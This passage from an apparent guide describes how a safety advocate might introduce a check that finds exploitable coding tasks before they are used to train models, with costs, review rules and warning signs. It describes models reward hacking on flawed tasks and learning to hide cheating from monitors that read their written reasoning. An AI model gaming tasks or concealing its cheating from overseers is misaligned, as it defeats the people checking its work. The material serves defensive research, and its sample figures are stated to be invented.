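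Persuading engineers to protect the model's written reasoning is harder. Many models write notes before they act, and another model can search these notes for signs of cheating. An engineer may be tempted to lower the score whenever the notes mention cheating. Rogero warns that this can teach the model to keep cheating without mentioning it in the notes. Leaving the notes out of the score most benefits the people who later monitor the model, along with the public, while the engineer gives up a quick way to make her own results look cleaner. An appeal to her interests is therefore weak, so a manager would probably have to make the rule and accept the less flattering results.

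### A plan for 400 tasks

Figures in this plan are invented unless a source is named. A team has 400 new coding tasks, 20 of them flawed. The check catches 16 of the flawed tasks but also flags 38 sound ones. Reviewing the 54 flagged tasks for half an hour each takes 27 hours, or about 1.7 hours per flaw found, calculated as for static analysis. If the check flags only eight sound tasks, the 24 reviews take 12 hours, or 0.75 hours per flaw found.

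The advocate should therefore reduce false alarms before showing anyone the check. She can require the hack agent's solution to give a different result from the correct one on at least one input the task describes. Rajan's comparisons, including three rounds of attacks by Sonnet 5.5, cost $14.36 for 49 tasks, so 400 tasks would cost about $117 at the same rate. The stricter rule might discard some real flaws, so she should try it first on tasks whose flaws she already knows.

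Half an hour per review is optimistic. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. At that pace, the plan's 24 reviews would take 48 hours, or three hours per flaw found. But the team may have more than 20 flawed tasks. If 22% of the 400 tasks were flawed and the original, noisier check worked equally well, it would find about 70 flaws. With half-hour reviews, that would take 0.7 hours per flaw.

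Two engineers who write tasks themselves do the reviews, and their manager takes other work off their schedules to give them time that many security champions never got. The advocate reviews first, starting with her own tasks in front of the team. Even with only eight false alarms, one warning in three is wrong, so a reviewer confirms the flaw before the task's author hears about it. The author then receives the cheating solution and a suggested repair.

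A task author who disagrees with a review can ask for a second one from someone who hasn't seen the first. If the author still disagrees, the person responsible for the training run decides, not the advocate, who would be judging her own project. That person may use the task anyway, giving a reason in writing. A reviewer then reads some of the model's highest-scoring attempts at the task during training.

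The check is voluntary for the first two batches. If no more than a third of its warnings are wrong and each flaw takes less than an hour to find, it becomes the default for new tasks, which is as far as Android went in requiring memory-safe languages. People who wrote older tasks don't have to do anything unless the model's attempts reveal a flaw. Tasks without a known correct solution are exempt because the check has nothing to compare the hack agent's answer with.

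The team stops the checks if finding a flaw takes more than three hours in two consecutive batches. The pace Dan and colleagues report is just within that limit. The team also tests whether the check reduces cheating. It takes another 400 tasks, checks a random half, and trains a small model on all of them, which it won't release. If each half has ten flawed tasks and the check finds eight in its half, the model could cheat on two checked tasks and ten unchecked ones. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The result would be less clear if the model overlooked some of the flaws, so the team repeats the trial once. It ends the checks if neither trial shows less cheating on the checked half.

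The advocate should agree on these limits with the team before the first batch. Colleagues who help set the limits have more control over the practice, and she can't move them later to protect the practice.

### Signs of failure and what to do about them

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers dismiss warnings within a minute, without opening the cheating solution | Too many earlier warnings were wrong or unimportant | Switch off the kind of warning they dismiss most, and restore it only after a sample shows that it is reliable |
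| Authors split new tasks into small changes because the check skips changes under 50 lines | The check holds up their work | Run it overnight, and check the finished task once instead of each change |
| Nobody says anything about the check in meetings | The check may be working, or people may fear that an objection will look careless about safety | Ask each engineer privately how much time it took that week and what she would drop |

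The advocate can measure the first sign from the review tool's records. She might also want to plant flawed tasks to catch inattentive reviewers. If she does this secretly, colleagues will reasonably feel that she is testing them instead of the tasks. She could tell them in advance that each batch will contain two planted flaws, and publish only how many the whole team found.

Splitting a task is a rational response to a rule that penalizes large changes, so reprimanding authors would probably lead them to find a less visible way around the rule. If they still split tasks once the delay is gone, the advocate should ask them why before she changes the rule again.

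Silence is the hardest sign to interpret. The advocate can make criticism easier by opening a meeting by describing a warning that wasted her own time or a flaw that the check missed. When someone objects, she should report at the next meeting what she changed in response, or why she changed nothing. If the private answers are also favourable and reviewers still open the warnings, she can take the silence as a sign that the check has become routine.
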